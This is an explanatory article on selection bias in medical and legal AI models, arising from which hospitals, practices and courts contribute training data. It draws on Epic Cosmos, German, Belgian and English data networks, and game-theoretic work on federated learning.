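# Selection bias from which institutions consent to contribute training data

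## What is selection bias from institutional consent?

Selection bias from institutional consent is systematic error in an AI model that arises because the organizations that shared records for training differ from those where people use the model. It matters most for specialized models in medicine and law, because hospitals, clinics, courts and law firms hold the records those models need, and each institution, or whoever controls its records, decides whether to release them.

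Suppose a company wants to predict which patients will be back in hospital within thirty days of going home. Forty hospitals agree to share their records, most of them large teaching hospitals in cities. The company trains a model on those records and sells it to two hundred other hospitals, many of them small and rural, that shared nothing. At the forty, doctors book a follow-up appointment for nearly every patient they are worried about, so patients without one are usually in good shape, and the model gives them low risk scores. At a rural hospital with no specialist clinic within an hour's drive, very sick patients go home without an appointment too. They also get low scores, so the nurse who phones high-risk patients after discharge never calls them. The training records were all accurate, but the model makes this error because the hospitals that agreed to share them differ from the rural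 hospitals using it.

An institution whose records went into training is a contributor, and one whose records did not is a non-contributor. The target population is all the institutions where the developer intends people to use the model, together with the people they serve. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) traces selection bias to non-uniform sampling, in which some patients are more likely than others to enter a study, so the study population differs from the target population. One of its examples is a patient who drops out before anyone records the outcome. When a whole hospital is missing, the data lack all its patients, along with its equipment, its practices and its way of filling in forms.

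Law has the same problem. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts how lawsuits end. If its developer trains it only on cases from certain jurisdictions, it may perform badly in others, where precedent, procedure and judges' tendencies differ. The tool would fail the same way whether the other courts had refused to release their cases or nobody had asked them.

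### Who consents, and what silence means

Institution-level consent is an organization's decision to share the records it holds, whereas patient consent is a person's decision about the records that describe them. A hospital can withhold its records even if every patient would share theirs, and a patient can refuse even if the hospital has agreed to share. A hospital's refusal excludes the histories of all its patients, while a patient's refusal excludes only their own.

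Consent regimes differ in how they treat an institution that does nothing. Under opt-in, its records stay out until it agrees; under opt-out, they go in unless it objects; and under compulsory sharing, it must supply them whether or not it agrees. Cosmos, a research database run by the American health-record software company Epic, is opt-in. In *The Cosmos Collaborative*, Tarabichi, Frees and colleagues (2021) also call it "all or none" because a member cannot contribute only part of its data or approve each query that others run on it. They note that this loss of control may worry health systems. An opt-in database leaves out both the systems that decline because of this worry and those that never consider joining.

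The European Union requires institutions to share health records but lets patients opt out. Its European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, covers the "secondary use" of health records, meaning research, statistics, policy-making and similar purposes beyond a patient's own care. Patients may object to secondary use at any time without giving reasons, according to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* (2025). Hospitals and other record holders must share most kinds of data from 26 March 2029, and some others, such as genetic data, from two years later, according to DG SANTE's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), a guide from the European Commission's health department. Once a national access body asks for data, the holder has three months to deliver it and can get three more for a good reason, as Inside Privacy's *The European Health Data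 Space from the Health Data Holder's Perspective* explains.

Even a legal requirement to share data will not put every record into every dataset. Data holders must describe what they have, but they hand it over only after an access body approves an application for it. A model's training data will therefore depend on what its developer requests and which patients have objected. The law does not cover paper records.

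### Four gates between a record and a model

Before a model can train on an institution's records, four conditions must be met in order: the institution must be eligible, it must be able to share its data, it must agree to do so, and the data must remain after checking and cleaning. Cosmos illustrates all four.

Only Epic's customers can join Cosmos. Epic holds 43.7 percent of the market for record systems in acute-care hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). A hospital that bought a competitor's product is excluded even if its managers are willing to share data.

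An eligible hospital must also be able to share its data. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* (Howat, Martell and colleagues, 2026) explains that before sending anything, an organization has to translate its local codes, such as those for diagnoses and laboratory tests, into standard vocabularies. Many have already done most of this for ordinary clinical purposes, but others have not. Some local rules also forbid contributing certain data, such as HIV records, and the *Cosmos Publication Checklist* (2026) warns researchers that some organizations filter out data because of state or local requirements. A hospital can therefore contribute most of its data but none on a particular disease.

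The next gate is agreement, which corresponds to institution-level consent. Nearly two-thirds of Epic's customers worldwide had joined Cosmos when Becker's Hospital Review published *‘This isn’t just hype’: CIOs react to Epic’s latest AI moves*. The others had not necessarily refused. Baptist Health South Florida was among them, and one of its executives expected it to join.

Last, the recipients of the data decide which records to accept. Epic opens a new member's submissions to users only when they meet set thresholds. For instance, more than 95 percent of hospital admissions must carry an admission time, and fewer than 1 percent may show a discharge before the patient's birth or an admission after the patient's death. Model developers then filter the data further. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Comet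 on Cosmos, which then held records of about 300 million patients from 310 health systems. They kept only adults with at least two successive face-to-face visits within two years and dropped encounters such as cancelled appointments, which left 118 million patients. They designed the visit rule to screen out patients who get their main care elsewhere, so someone who uses a contributing hospital only for emergencies can be missing from the training data even if the hospital shared all its records.

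An institution's inclusion probability is its chance of passing all four gates, and the other gates can matter more than agreement. In an invented example, 30 percent of rural hospitals use the right software, half of those can prepare their data, 80 percent of those agree to contribute, and 80 percent of those pass the quality checks. Multiplying the four rates gives an inclusion probability of about 10 percent. The corresponding rates for city hospitals are 60, 90, 60 and 95 percent, which give about 31 percent. City hospitals are therefore about three times as likely to end up in the training data, even though rural hospitals agree more often when they reach that gate.

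A finished dataset can show that rural hospitals are scarce but not why. Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI*, reviewed 23 national networks of American health records. They found that health systems were reluctant to share for reasons of privacy, ownership and competition, and that regulation and restrictive agreements kept some data from being moved. Reluctance affects whether an institution agrees to share and regulation affects whether it can, but the data is missing either way. Comparing a list of Epic's customers with a list of Cosmos members would separate the ineligible hospitals from those that were eligible but didn't join. Distinguishing refusal from inability also requires a record of whom the organizers asked and how each one answered. Without that record, it is safer to call a missing institution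 absent than to say it refused.

### Pooled and federated training

Developers can train one model on many institutions' records in two ways. In pooled training, institutions send copies of their records to one place. Members of Cosmos, for example, send encrypted documents to Epic's computers in Wisconsin, where software merges the records of patients who have visited several members. The developer then runs the training program on the whole collection, repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that its predictions fit the records better. An institution with many records influences the parameters more than one with few.

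In federated learning, institutions keep their records and receive a copy of the model to train. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which a coordinator selects participants, the participants train the model locally, and the coordinator combines the results. The simplest way to combine them is federated averaging. One round of it can be shown with a model that has a single parameter, the weight it gives to a patient's age, which starts at 0.50.

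1. The coordinator sends the model, with its weight of 0.50, to hospitals A and B.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients. Hospital A, with 8,000 records, arrives at 0.60. Hospital B, with 2,000, arrives at 0.30.
3. Each hospital returns its new weight to the coordinator and keeps its records.
4. The coordinator averages the two weights in proportion to the number of records: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54. The next round starts from 0.54.

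Suppose hospital C has 10,000 records but took no part. Training on its records would have produced a weight of 0.20, and including that weight would have made the average 0.37. Federated learning may make it easier for hospital C to pass the gates of ability and agreement, because its records would stay on site. But if it stays out, its patients have no influence on the model, just as they would have none on a pooled model that left them out. Taik and colleagues add that participants do not all take part equally or consistently, often because they lack computing power or data, so a hospital can take part and still have little influence on the model.

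### AUC, calibration and external validation

AUC (area under the curve) is one of two measures that recur in studies of medical prediction. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three patients who do not. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores of the patients without sepsis, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

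The same model can have very different AUCs depending on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined a sepsis model built into Epic's software across 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. A comparison of AUCs between contributing and non-contributing institutions therefore means little unless both groups' AUCs are calculated the same way.

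AUC also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. If all five scores in the example were halved, their ranking would not change and the AUC would stay at 0.83, although every predicted risk would be half what it was. Calibration captures this difference because it is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. Suppose a model assigns a 10 percent risk to 200 patients. If 20 of them fall ill, the model is well calibrated for that group. If 30 do, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.5 and the true risk is 15 percent. A hospital that uses the model to treat everyone with a risk above 12 percent would then treat none of these patients, though it should treat all of them.

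External validation means testing a model on data from institutions that took no part in building it. The company with forty contributors might find an AUC of 0.84 on new patients from those forty and 0.76 at ten hospitals that shared no data. The difference, 0.08, is the participation gap. Real gaps are harder to interpret. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* tested a model meant for general practice on patients from two Dutch hospitals. At a teaching hospital in the south, the AUC was 0.80, and 163 patients had sepsis where the model implied about 116, a ratio of 1.4. At an academic centre in the north, the AUC was 0.70. But the two datasets used different definitions of sepsis, so some of the difference in AUC may come from the definitions rather than the hospitals.

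Many developers test their models on held-out patients from the contributing institutions, which is not external validation. Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on a random tenth of their patients, who came from the same health systems as the rest. Its AUC of 0.93 for predicting chronic heart failure, in patients whose cholesterol treatment had just changed, therefore measures performance only at contributing health systems. Epic does narrow the target population by limiting tools built on Cosmos to health systems that contribute to it. Fierce Healthcare reported that Epic plans to put a Cosmos-trained model called Curiosity into its record software in March 2027 and offer it to any organization contributing to the database. A health system that joins after the training run can still get the model, even though it contributed none of the training data.

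### Populations, practices and error profiles

Institutions that contribute data can differ from those that don't in their populations, such as the age, illnesses, income or ancestry of the people they treat, or the kinds of dispute that reach a court. They can also differ in their practices, including what clinicians or judges do and how they record it. Kukhareva and colleagues found that sites vary in which clinical facts they document and in the codes and units they use. The missing appointments at the rural hospital were a difference in practice, and the model would have made errors there even if rural and city patients had been equally old and ill.

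Both can change a model's error profile, the pattern of where and how it fails. Suppose a sepsis model misses 20 of every 100 cases at both a contributing hospital and a non-contributing one. At the contributor the misses are spread across the wards, but at the non-contributor 18 of the 20 are dialysis patients. Only a breakdown by type of patient would reveal that the model is dangerous to use in the second hospital's dialysis unit. Waxler and colleagues evaluated Comet across their test patients as a whole and left performance within particular groups to later work.

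## Which hospitals and clinics contribute their data?

Hospitals and clinics that contribute records tend to be larger and more urban than the rest, though the difference varies between databases. Researchers measure it by comparing contributors with more complete sources, such as a census, national hospital statistics or a register to which every hospital must report. Most of these comparisons describe patients, and only a few describe hospitals. The most careful comparison of hospitals, from Belgium, shows large differences.

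### Where medical AI gets its records

In 2020 three Stanford researchers reviewed five years of peer-reviewed papers on training deep-learning models (large neural networks) to help diagnose patients, to find out where the patients came from. Of the American studies whose data they could place, 71 percent used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60 percent used patients from those states only, according to *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Thirteen other states supplied a little data and thirty-four supplied none. One of the three researchers, the physician Amit Kaushal, pointed out that the gap also limits which models people build, because a researcher with data from three states won't notice illnesses that are common elsewhere.

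The researchers did not test whether the models made more mistakes in the missing states. They also counted studies, so one hospital can account for a large share of the total if many teams reuse its data. MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from one teaching hospital in Boston, is one of the most widely used datasets for training clinical AI, according to *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (2024). Teams can download it after accepting its terms of use, but they have to negotiate for records from a hospital with no public dataset.

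Narrower reviews show a similar concentration. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (2025) covers 30 studies of software that summarizes patients' notes. Nineteen used American data, three used Chinese data, and half worked on notes from intensive care. MIMIC, which began as an intensive-care collection, probably explains part of both the American and the intensive-care shares. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) puts the share of public abdominal CT data from the United States, Canada and Europe at about 75 percent.

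*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a broader count from 2026, covers 164 studies that reported a location. China had the most, with 47 studies of Chinese patients, compared with 31 of American patients. About 5 percent of the patient groups came from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries. Within China and the United States, most patients came from affluent regions or cities. However, these patients took part in studies of the models, and their records were not necessarily used for training, so a model trained in Boston and tested in Shanghai would count toward China's total.

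### Who is in Epic Cosmos

Cosmos, the opt-in database for Epic's customers, is far larger than any of these collections, and its staff and users have described its patients in detail. Tarabichi and colleagues counted 75 contributing sites and 60 million patients in August 2020. Howat and colleagues, some of whom work for Epic, counted 337 organizations and 300 million patients by April 2025. Epic now reports 2,346 hospitals, 52,400 clinics and 310 million patients. Most contributors are American, with a few in Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. They range from academic medical centres to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

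Cosmos covers fewer than nine in ten Americans, even though its 300 million patient records come close to the population of the United States. It holds a record for anyone a member has treated since installing Epic, in some cases decades ago, and some of those people have died. Some patients also appear twice. Tarabichi and colleagues cite one test in which Epic's matching software missed about 3 percent of the patients it should have recognized at a second hospital, and older tests in which it may have missed up to 15 percent.

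Epic claims in *About Cosmos* that its database "provides a representative sample of patients who seek healthcare". The company's evidence is a comparison with the US Census, which counts everyone, whether or not they seek care. Howat and colleagues published the figures behind a comparison of this kind, some of which appear below.

| Group | Share of US patients in Cosmos | Share in Census data |
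|---|---|---|
| Female | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| White | 73.1% | 75.4% |
| Black or African American | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Asian | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| Aged 0 to 15 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Aged 75 or over | 13.7% | 6.7% |
| Living in the most socially vulnerable quarter of areas | 22.6% | 25.0% |

Howat and colleagues call the Cosmos and Census distributions similar, which is fair for sex and for Black patients, but the share of Asian patients in Cosmos is little more than half the Census figure, and the share of people over 75 is twice as high. Differences in record-keeping may account for some of this. Cosmos lists 12.6 percent of its patients as "other" race, against 2.2 percent in the Census, so some Asian patients may be recorded as "other". Health systems often don't learn of deaths outside hospital, so some of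 the patients over 75 may have died. Older people also see doctors more often, which makes them more likely to appear in the data.

The percentages leave out patients whose information is missing. In May 2025 Cosmos had no social vulnerability score for 53 percent of its patients, no insurance type for 43 percent and no ethnicity for 20 percent. The close match on vulnerability therefore describes fewer than half of the patients.

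Even when a database matches the population overall, the part a developer uses may not. White patients make up a slightly smaller share of Cosmos than of the Census. But *Epidemiology of Cancer‐Associated Venous Thromboembolism Across the United States* (2026) reports that they were over-represented among the 1.6 million Cosmos patients with newly diagnosed cancer, while Asian and Hispanic patients were under-represented. In *Age, Rather Than Social Vulnerability, Is Associated With Disparities in Prescription Patterns* (2026), 93.4 percent of a group of Cosmos patients with inflammatory bowel disease lived in urban areas. A bowel-disease model trained on that group would learn from very few rural patients.

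None of these figures describes the hospitals. Howat and colleagues list the types of institution that contribute but do not compare their proportions with national ones. In 2020, 25 of the 75 sites were academic medical centres, and Tarabichi and colleagues wrote that the kind of hospital system that tends to buy Epic is a major limit on how far results generalize. Neither paper covers staffing or local practice. If Cosmos lost the rural hospital that sends very sick patients home without a follow-up appointment, and gained a suburban hospital whose patients had the same mix of ages, sexes and races, every demographic row in the table would stay the same. But the training data would no longer show that a missing appointment can mean there is no clinic nearby.

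Cosmos also lacks records of care outside Epic's systems. About 63 percent of its patients have information from only one organization. Some of them go nowhere else, and others also see doctors who use different software, but the two groups can't be told apart in the database.

### A German network and its hospitals

Tiplu, a German software company, runs a federated-learning network of hospitals. In *Representativeness of a German AI-enabled data network for secondary epidemiological analysis*, Eichhorn, Mitze and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Tiplu, compared 8.1 million hospital stays in the network with national figures from the Federal Statistical Office for 2016 to 2022. The network had 96 hospitals, or 5.0 percent of those in Germany.

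The network's patients closely matched patients nationally. No age group's share differed by more than 0.24 percentage points from the national figure, and the largest gap in length of stay was 0.84 points. Nineteen of the country's 20 most common diagnoses were also among the network's top 20. Eichhorn and colleagues ran no significance tests because, with millions of cases, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. They judged the gaps by their size in percentage points and concluded that the network was suitable for epidemiological research.

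Procedures to open narrowed heart arteries with a catheter made up 1.13 percent of procedures nationally and 0.60 percent in the network. The gap is only about half a percentage point, but it means the network had roughly half as many of these procedures as its size would suggest, so a model meant for heart patients would have fewer examples to learn from. Among ear, nose and throat diagnoses, sleep disorders made up 5.0 percent in the network and 2.0 percent nationally.

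Eichhorn and colleagues did not compare the hospitals' size, ownership, teaching status or staffing, but their totals suggest that contributing hospitals were larger than average. The network included 5.0 percent of German hospitals and supplied 6.3 percent of the country's cases, so its average hospital treated about a quarter more patients than the national average. Its hospitals were also spread unevenly across the country's regions.

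### A Belgian register with a complete list of hospitals

To study which institutions take part, researchers need a list of all those that could have. *Completeness and selection bias of a Belgian multidisciplinary, registration-based study* (Vanbraband, Van Damme and colleagues, 2022) examined EFFECT, a voluntary project that collected details of how hospitals treated women with cancer of the body of the womb between 2012 and 2016. EFFECT aimed to improve care and trained no AI model. Cancer registration is compulsory in Belgium, and the national registry captures at least 98 percent of new cases. By linking the registry to health-insurance records, Vanbraband and colleagues identified the 101 hospitals that treated these women and saw which of them had joined.

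Fifty-five hospitals had joined. Thirty-four percent of hospitals that treated fewer than ten such patients a year joined, compared with 71 percent of those that treated 10 to 19 and 80 percent of those that treated 20 or more. Participation also varied by region, with 64 percent of Flemish hospitals joining and 33 percent of hospitals in Wallonia, Belgium's mostly French-speaking south.

If small hospitals were concentrated in Wallonia, one of these patterns might merely reflect the other. Vanbraband and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed. Among the smallest hospitals, 17 joined and 33 did not, for odds of 0.52. Among the largest, 16 joined and 4 did not, for odds of 4. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.13. After adjustment for region, university status and ownership, the ratio was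 0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.61). The interval is wide because only four of the largest hospitals stayed out. The adjusted odds ratio for Walloon hospitals compared with Flemish ones was 0.28. University status and ownership made no clear difference once size and region were in the model.

The 46 hospitals that stayed out treated 28 percent of the patients, and treated them somewhat differently. They operated about as often as the participants, but 42 percent of their operations were radical hysterectomies, which remove more tissue, compared with 35 percent at participating hospitals. About 11 percent of their patients were never discussed at a meeting of specialists from several departments, compared with 6 percent. They also left out the score for a patient's general health in 20 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent. Vanbraband and colleagues do not claim that these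 differences amount to worse care. If a model were trained only on the participants' data, both the treatment and the gaps in the records at the other 46 hospitals would differ from its training data.

Participating hospitals also left out some of their eligible patients. The median hospital registered 86 percent, and the patients left out were more often frail, untreated or close to death. Among women who had surgery, 12 of the 3,318 on the register died within 30 days, as did 10 of the 441 whom the same hospitals left off it. The death rate was therefore 0.36 percent on the register but 0.59 percent for both groups combined. Staff chose which patients to enter in EFFECT, so an automatic feed like the one that supplies Cosmos is less prone to this problem.

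PROCARE, an earlier Belgian register for rectal cancer, had similar gaps. Vanbraband and colleagues report that 72 percent of hospitals took part and entered 56 percent of their cases, and that small, Walloon and non-university hospitals were less likely to join.

### General practices in England

General practices, where family doctors work, hold most of the everyday medical history of people in England. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a research service run by the UK's medicines regulator, collects anonymized records from practices that volunteer. Its two main databases are GOLD, for practices that use Vision software, and Aurum, for English practices that use EMIS Web.

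*Clinical indications associated with new opioid use for pain management* (2024) counts 1,345 of the UK's 8,178 practices in Aurum, about 16 percent. *Cannabis Use and Analgesic Prescribing in UK Primary Care* (2025) reports that by December 2023 Aurum had 1,589 active practices and 16 million registered patients, or 20 percent of UK practices and 24 percent of the UK population. Contributing practices therefore had about a fifth more patients than the average practice, although some of the difference may come from comparing English practices with the whole UK. *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* (2015) also describes CPRD practices as slightly larger than average.

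*Completeness and representativeness of small area socioeconomic data* (2022), by Mahadevan, Harley and colleagues at CPRD, compared CPRD's practices and patients with the general population. The researchers ranked neighbourhoods in ten equal bands from least to most deprived, so the national average is 5.5. Patients in England averaged 5.52, while practices across the UK averaged 6.06, which means the practices were in somewhat more deprived areas. The averages can differ because fewer than 45 percent of the English patients lived in an area in the same fifth of the deprivation ranking as their practice. Of both practices and patients, 85 percent were in urban areas, compared with 82 percent of the population.

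Part of the pattern came from recruitment. An earlier analysis, published in 2018, found Aurum's patients slightly less deprived than the English population. CPRD then recruited practices in poorer areas, with an average rank of 6.51. The mix of contributors therefore depends on which practices CPRD approaches as well as which ones agree.

GOLD has changed much more. *Data Resource Profile Update* (Sanchez-Santos, Axson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of practices in England contributing to GOLD fell from 118 to 7 between April 2018 and January 2024. By then GOLD covered 0.1 percent of England's population, compared with 29 percent of Scotland's and 32 percent of Wales's. Its current patients matched the UK population fairly well on age and sex, even though about five in six people in the UK live in England. An age and sex comparison, such as Epic's or Tiplu's, can therefore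 show a good match even when most of a country is missing from the data.

The change also affects anyone who trains a model on GOLD. About 60 percent of all patients ever in the database were English, but fewer than 2 percent of current patients are. A developer who used every record would therefore get data from a very different mix of health services than one who used only current patients.

### Refusal, capacity, software and convenience

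The gaps that are easiest to explain come from software. Only Epic's customers can join Cosmos. Similarly, English practices that use software from TPP, one of the country's main suppliers, cannot contribute to GOLD or Aurum because neither takes data from that system. The number of English practices in GOLD fell after Vision's share of the English market fell. Practices that switched to EMIS could keep contributing through Aurum, and CPRD encouraged them to, so a practice that left GOLD may still be a contributor.

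Much of the geographic concentration probably arises because teams reuse data they can easily get. The Stanford count does not show whether anyone asked hospitals in the thirty-four missing states for data. Hospitals' capacity to share data also plays a part. Curtis Langlotz, another of the Stanford researchers, said that making datasets public is expensive and that centres elsewhere need resources before they can contribute.

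The Belgian study comes closest to measuring institution-level consent, because the organizers tried to inform every hospital about EFFECT. Vanbraband and colleagues could not say why 46 hospitals did not take part. They suggest that small and Walloon hospitals may have heard less about the project, and that small ones may have lacked the staff, money or technical support, but they did not test either idea. Eichhorn and colleagues do not say which German hospitals Tiplu approached, so it is unclear whether the other 95 percent declined or were never asked.

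In England, the practices outside Aurum include some that use other software, some that CPRD may never have approached and perhaps some that said no, and the published totals do not separate these groups. A practice that joins must also agree separately before CPRD can link its patients' records to other data. Mahadevan and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the English patients had no linked information about their area, in some cases because the practice had not agreed to the linkage and in others because the patient had objected or had no full postcode on file. None of these studies counts how many institutions were asked to share their records and refused.

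## Why do some institutions join and others stay out?

An institution has a reason to join a shared training project when the resulting model and any money, publications or influence it gains are worth more to it than the costs and risks of taking part. Theorists have worked out how much the model is worth to institutions of different sizes. Evidence on the costs, risks and other rewards comes mainly from interviews and surveys, and it does more than the theory to explain why large hospitals supply so much of the data.

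### A theory of voluntary federation

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, treat federated learning as a game in which each institution looks for the partners that will give it the most accurate model of its own patients. Averaging with partners makes an estimate from a few records more reliable, but because their patients differ, it also pulls the estimate towards people the institution doesn't treat.

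In the simplest version, each institution wants to estimate one average, such as the number of days its own patients take to recover from an operation. It works out the average for its own records, and a coordinator combines everyone's averages in proportion to their numbers of records, as in federated averaging. The expected squared error for institution j is then:

μₑ/N + σ² × [Σ nᵢ² + (N − nⱼ)²] / N²

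Here nⱼ is the number of records institution j holds, N is the total for its coalition (the institutions that train together), and Σ sums over only the other members. μₑ is the average variation among patients within an institution, and σ² is the variation between the institutions' true averages.

The first term is the error from having few records, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the error from partners whose data differ from the institution's own. It rises with the share of the data that comes from partners (the (N − nⱼ)² part). It also rises when one big partner supplies most of that data (the Σ nᵢ² part), because the peculiarities of many small partners tend to cancel out. An institution that trains alone has no second term, so its error is μₑ/nⱼ.

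Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with μₑ = 10 and σ² = 1, in which hospitals A and B have 5 records each and hospital C has 25. Alone, A has an error of 10/5 = 2 and C has an error of 10/25 = 0.40. If A and B train together, N is 10 and each has an error of 10/10 + (5² + 5²)/10² = 1.5. If all three train together, N is 35, A's error is 10/35 + (5² + 25² + 30²)/35² = 1.55, and C's is 10/35 + (5² + 5² + 10²)/35² = 0.41.

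| Who trains together | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The two small hospitals, A and B, pair up, and C stays out. C would do slightly better with one of them than alone, but that partner would leave C for the other small hospital to cut its own error from 1.72 to 1.5. The federation therefore trains on only 10 of the 35 records and has none from C, the hospital with the most data.

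When every institution has the same number of records, training together reduces their error only if that number is below μₑ/σ², which is 10 in this example. Three hospitals with 5 records each would cut their error from 2 to 1.3, but three with 25 each would double theirs from 0.4 to 0.8. The threshold is higher when patients vary more within each hospital and when the hospitals are more alike.

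### Adapting the shared model

Donahue and Kleinberg then let each institution mix the shared model with the one it trained alone, in whatever proportion suits it best. Their example has three hospitals with 30 records each and a fourth with 300. Under plain averaging, all four would train alone because they are above the threshold of 10. By the formula above, joining would raise the largest hospital's error from 0.033 to 0.097. With mixing, a federation of all four lowers the largest hospital's error from 0.0333 to 0.0326 and the smaller ones' from 0.333 to 0.280. No hospital gains by leaving on its own. But the three small hospitals would have an error of 0.278 without the large one, so this time they have a reason to exclude it.

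That reason disappears if each hospital can set a separate weight for every partner's model. A hospital can give zero weight to a partner that doesn't help, so an extra partner can't make its results worse. The errors in the example fall to 0.269 for the small hospitals and 0.0325 for the large one, and all four hospitals do best when they work together.

Even so, the large hospital's error falls by only about 2 percent, compared with 19 percent for the small ones, so a modest cost of joining could keep it out. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) adds such costs and unreliable connections to the same kind of game. It lets compatible groups train separate models, on the view that a single coalition of everyone can be undesirable.

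Donahue and Kleinberg also assume that an institution knows how many records it has but not whether its patients are unusual. A children's hospital or a cancer centre knows that its patients are unusual, so it would expect an averaged model to have a larger error than the formula gives.

### Why large centres often join anyway

The theory predicts that, with plain averaging, institutions with plenty of data will stay out. In practice, medical datasets often over-represent large academic centres, and in the Belgian cancer register the hospitals with the most patients were the most likely to take part.

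Part of the conflict arises because joining can mean different things. In the simplest version of the game, members must use the averaged model. A hospital that sends its records to a database such as Cosmos can still train its own model, so partners that differ from it do it no harm. Whether a hospital counts as small also depends on the task. One with a million patients may have only a dozen with a given rare cancer, and so need partners for that cancer.

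The theory also leaves out the staff time and money needed to take part, a burden that falls hardest on small institutions. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) describes a three-year project that linked nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries to train language models on clinical notes. Every site needed people who could run, debug and check the training jobs, and configuring firewalls alone took weeks. Peltonen and Chomutare conclude that most of such a project's budget has to go to coordination, governance and explaining one profession's terms to another, and that without deliberate intervention federated networks will concentrate power in institutions that already have it. In Donahue and Kleinberg's first example, each small hospital cut its error by 0.5 by pairing up. If connecting to a partner imposed a burden on each hospital equivalent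 to a 0.6 increase in error, neither would do it.

Large hospitals can bear these costs more easily. *The collaborations among healthcare systems, research institutions, and industry on artificial intelligence*, a survey of clinicians, found AI departments at 27 percent of tertiary hospitals, which provide the most specialized care, and at 8 percent of secondary ones. Seventy-nine percent of hospitals had no engineers working on AI research. Fifty-five percent of the clinicians preferred to share data free in exchange for joint publications or patents, and 25 percent preferred discounts on the resulting product. Publications and patents probably matter more to a university hospital than to a rural one, whose staff have little time for research.

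Another reward for joining is control over the project. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organizations, mostly in healthcare and finance. They found that in larger networks, an "inner circle" of the members with the most technical skill or the largest investment makes the decisions. An institution in that circle can choose what the model predicts and which patients it covers, which may be worth more to it than a 2 percent improvement in accuracy.

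The interviews also support the theory that networks form mostly among organizations of similar size, because institutions with the least data tend to gain the most from a shared model and the others regard this as unfair. One researcher expected the first major project in finance to come from two large banks, because a small company has neither the data nor the influence to start one. But plain averaging gives two data-rich banks little reason to cooperate, so they would need some other motive.

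Small hospitals may gain little from joining a federation if one member holds most of the records. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) left hospitals out of federations one at a time and tested the resulting models on the excluded hospital's patients. Depending on how the coordinator combined the updates, exclusion lowered accuracy by up to 34.4 percentage points for a Hungarian hospital in heart-disease data, and by up to 42 points for centres in a collection of skin images. But the five smaller skin-image centres lost between 0.0 and 0.7 points when the coordinator used the weighted median, which is the middle value after counting each hospital by its number of records. Under this rule, a centre with more than half the records always decides the result. These figures compare shared models trained with and without a hospital's data, so they overstate the loss to a hospital that could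 train a good model itself.

### Reasons institutions give for refusing

Institutions seldom publish their refusals, so researchers have learned the reasons mostly by interviewing the people involved. In 2022, Varhol, Robinson and colleagues interviewed 11 data custodians, who manage access to an organization's records, at nine Australian health organizations (*Attitudes towards data access and sharing health data for research*, 2025). The interviews covered research in general rather than AI training.

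Custodians often complained of legal uncertainty. One listed four laws that might apply to a single decision to release data, and complex requests could take up to 12 months. Custodians also worried about their organization's reputation, since trust takes years to build and can be lost quickly. Some described colleagues who treated the data as their own territory, and managers who preferred not to risk releasing datasets they did not know well. Most of the experienced custodians wanted to share. In small organizations one person often handled everything, while large ones had lawyers and privacy officers. But small organizations could also decide faster, and one custodian said, "We're not government. We can do what we need to do."

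Legal questions remain even when records stay on site. Kuo and colleagues found that each organization's legal team must approve a federated project, so a disagreement inside one organization can hold up all the others. Peltonen and Chomutare note that Europe has no legal framework for multi-country health data networks, and that national interpretations of its privacy law differ. Their partners spent months writing a code of conduct to manage risk and liability. They found no settled answer on who owns a model trained on several institutions' data. Panelists in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* rated culture, distrust and misaligned incentives as bigger obstacles than technology, and said that bringing in lawyers late causes friction.

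Competition matters most where data gives an organization an edge over its rivals. According to Taik and colleagues, the institutions in a federation often compete in the same market. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described intellectual property as a major concern, and one who worked in finance said that outside partners refused to talk to each other and would deal only with the coordinator.

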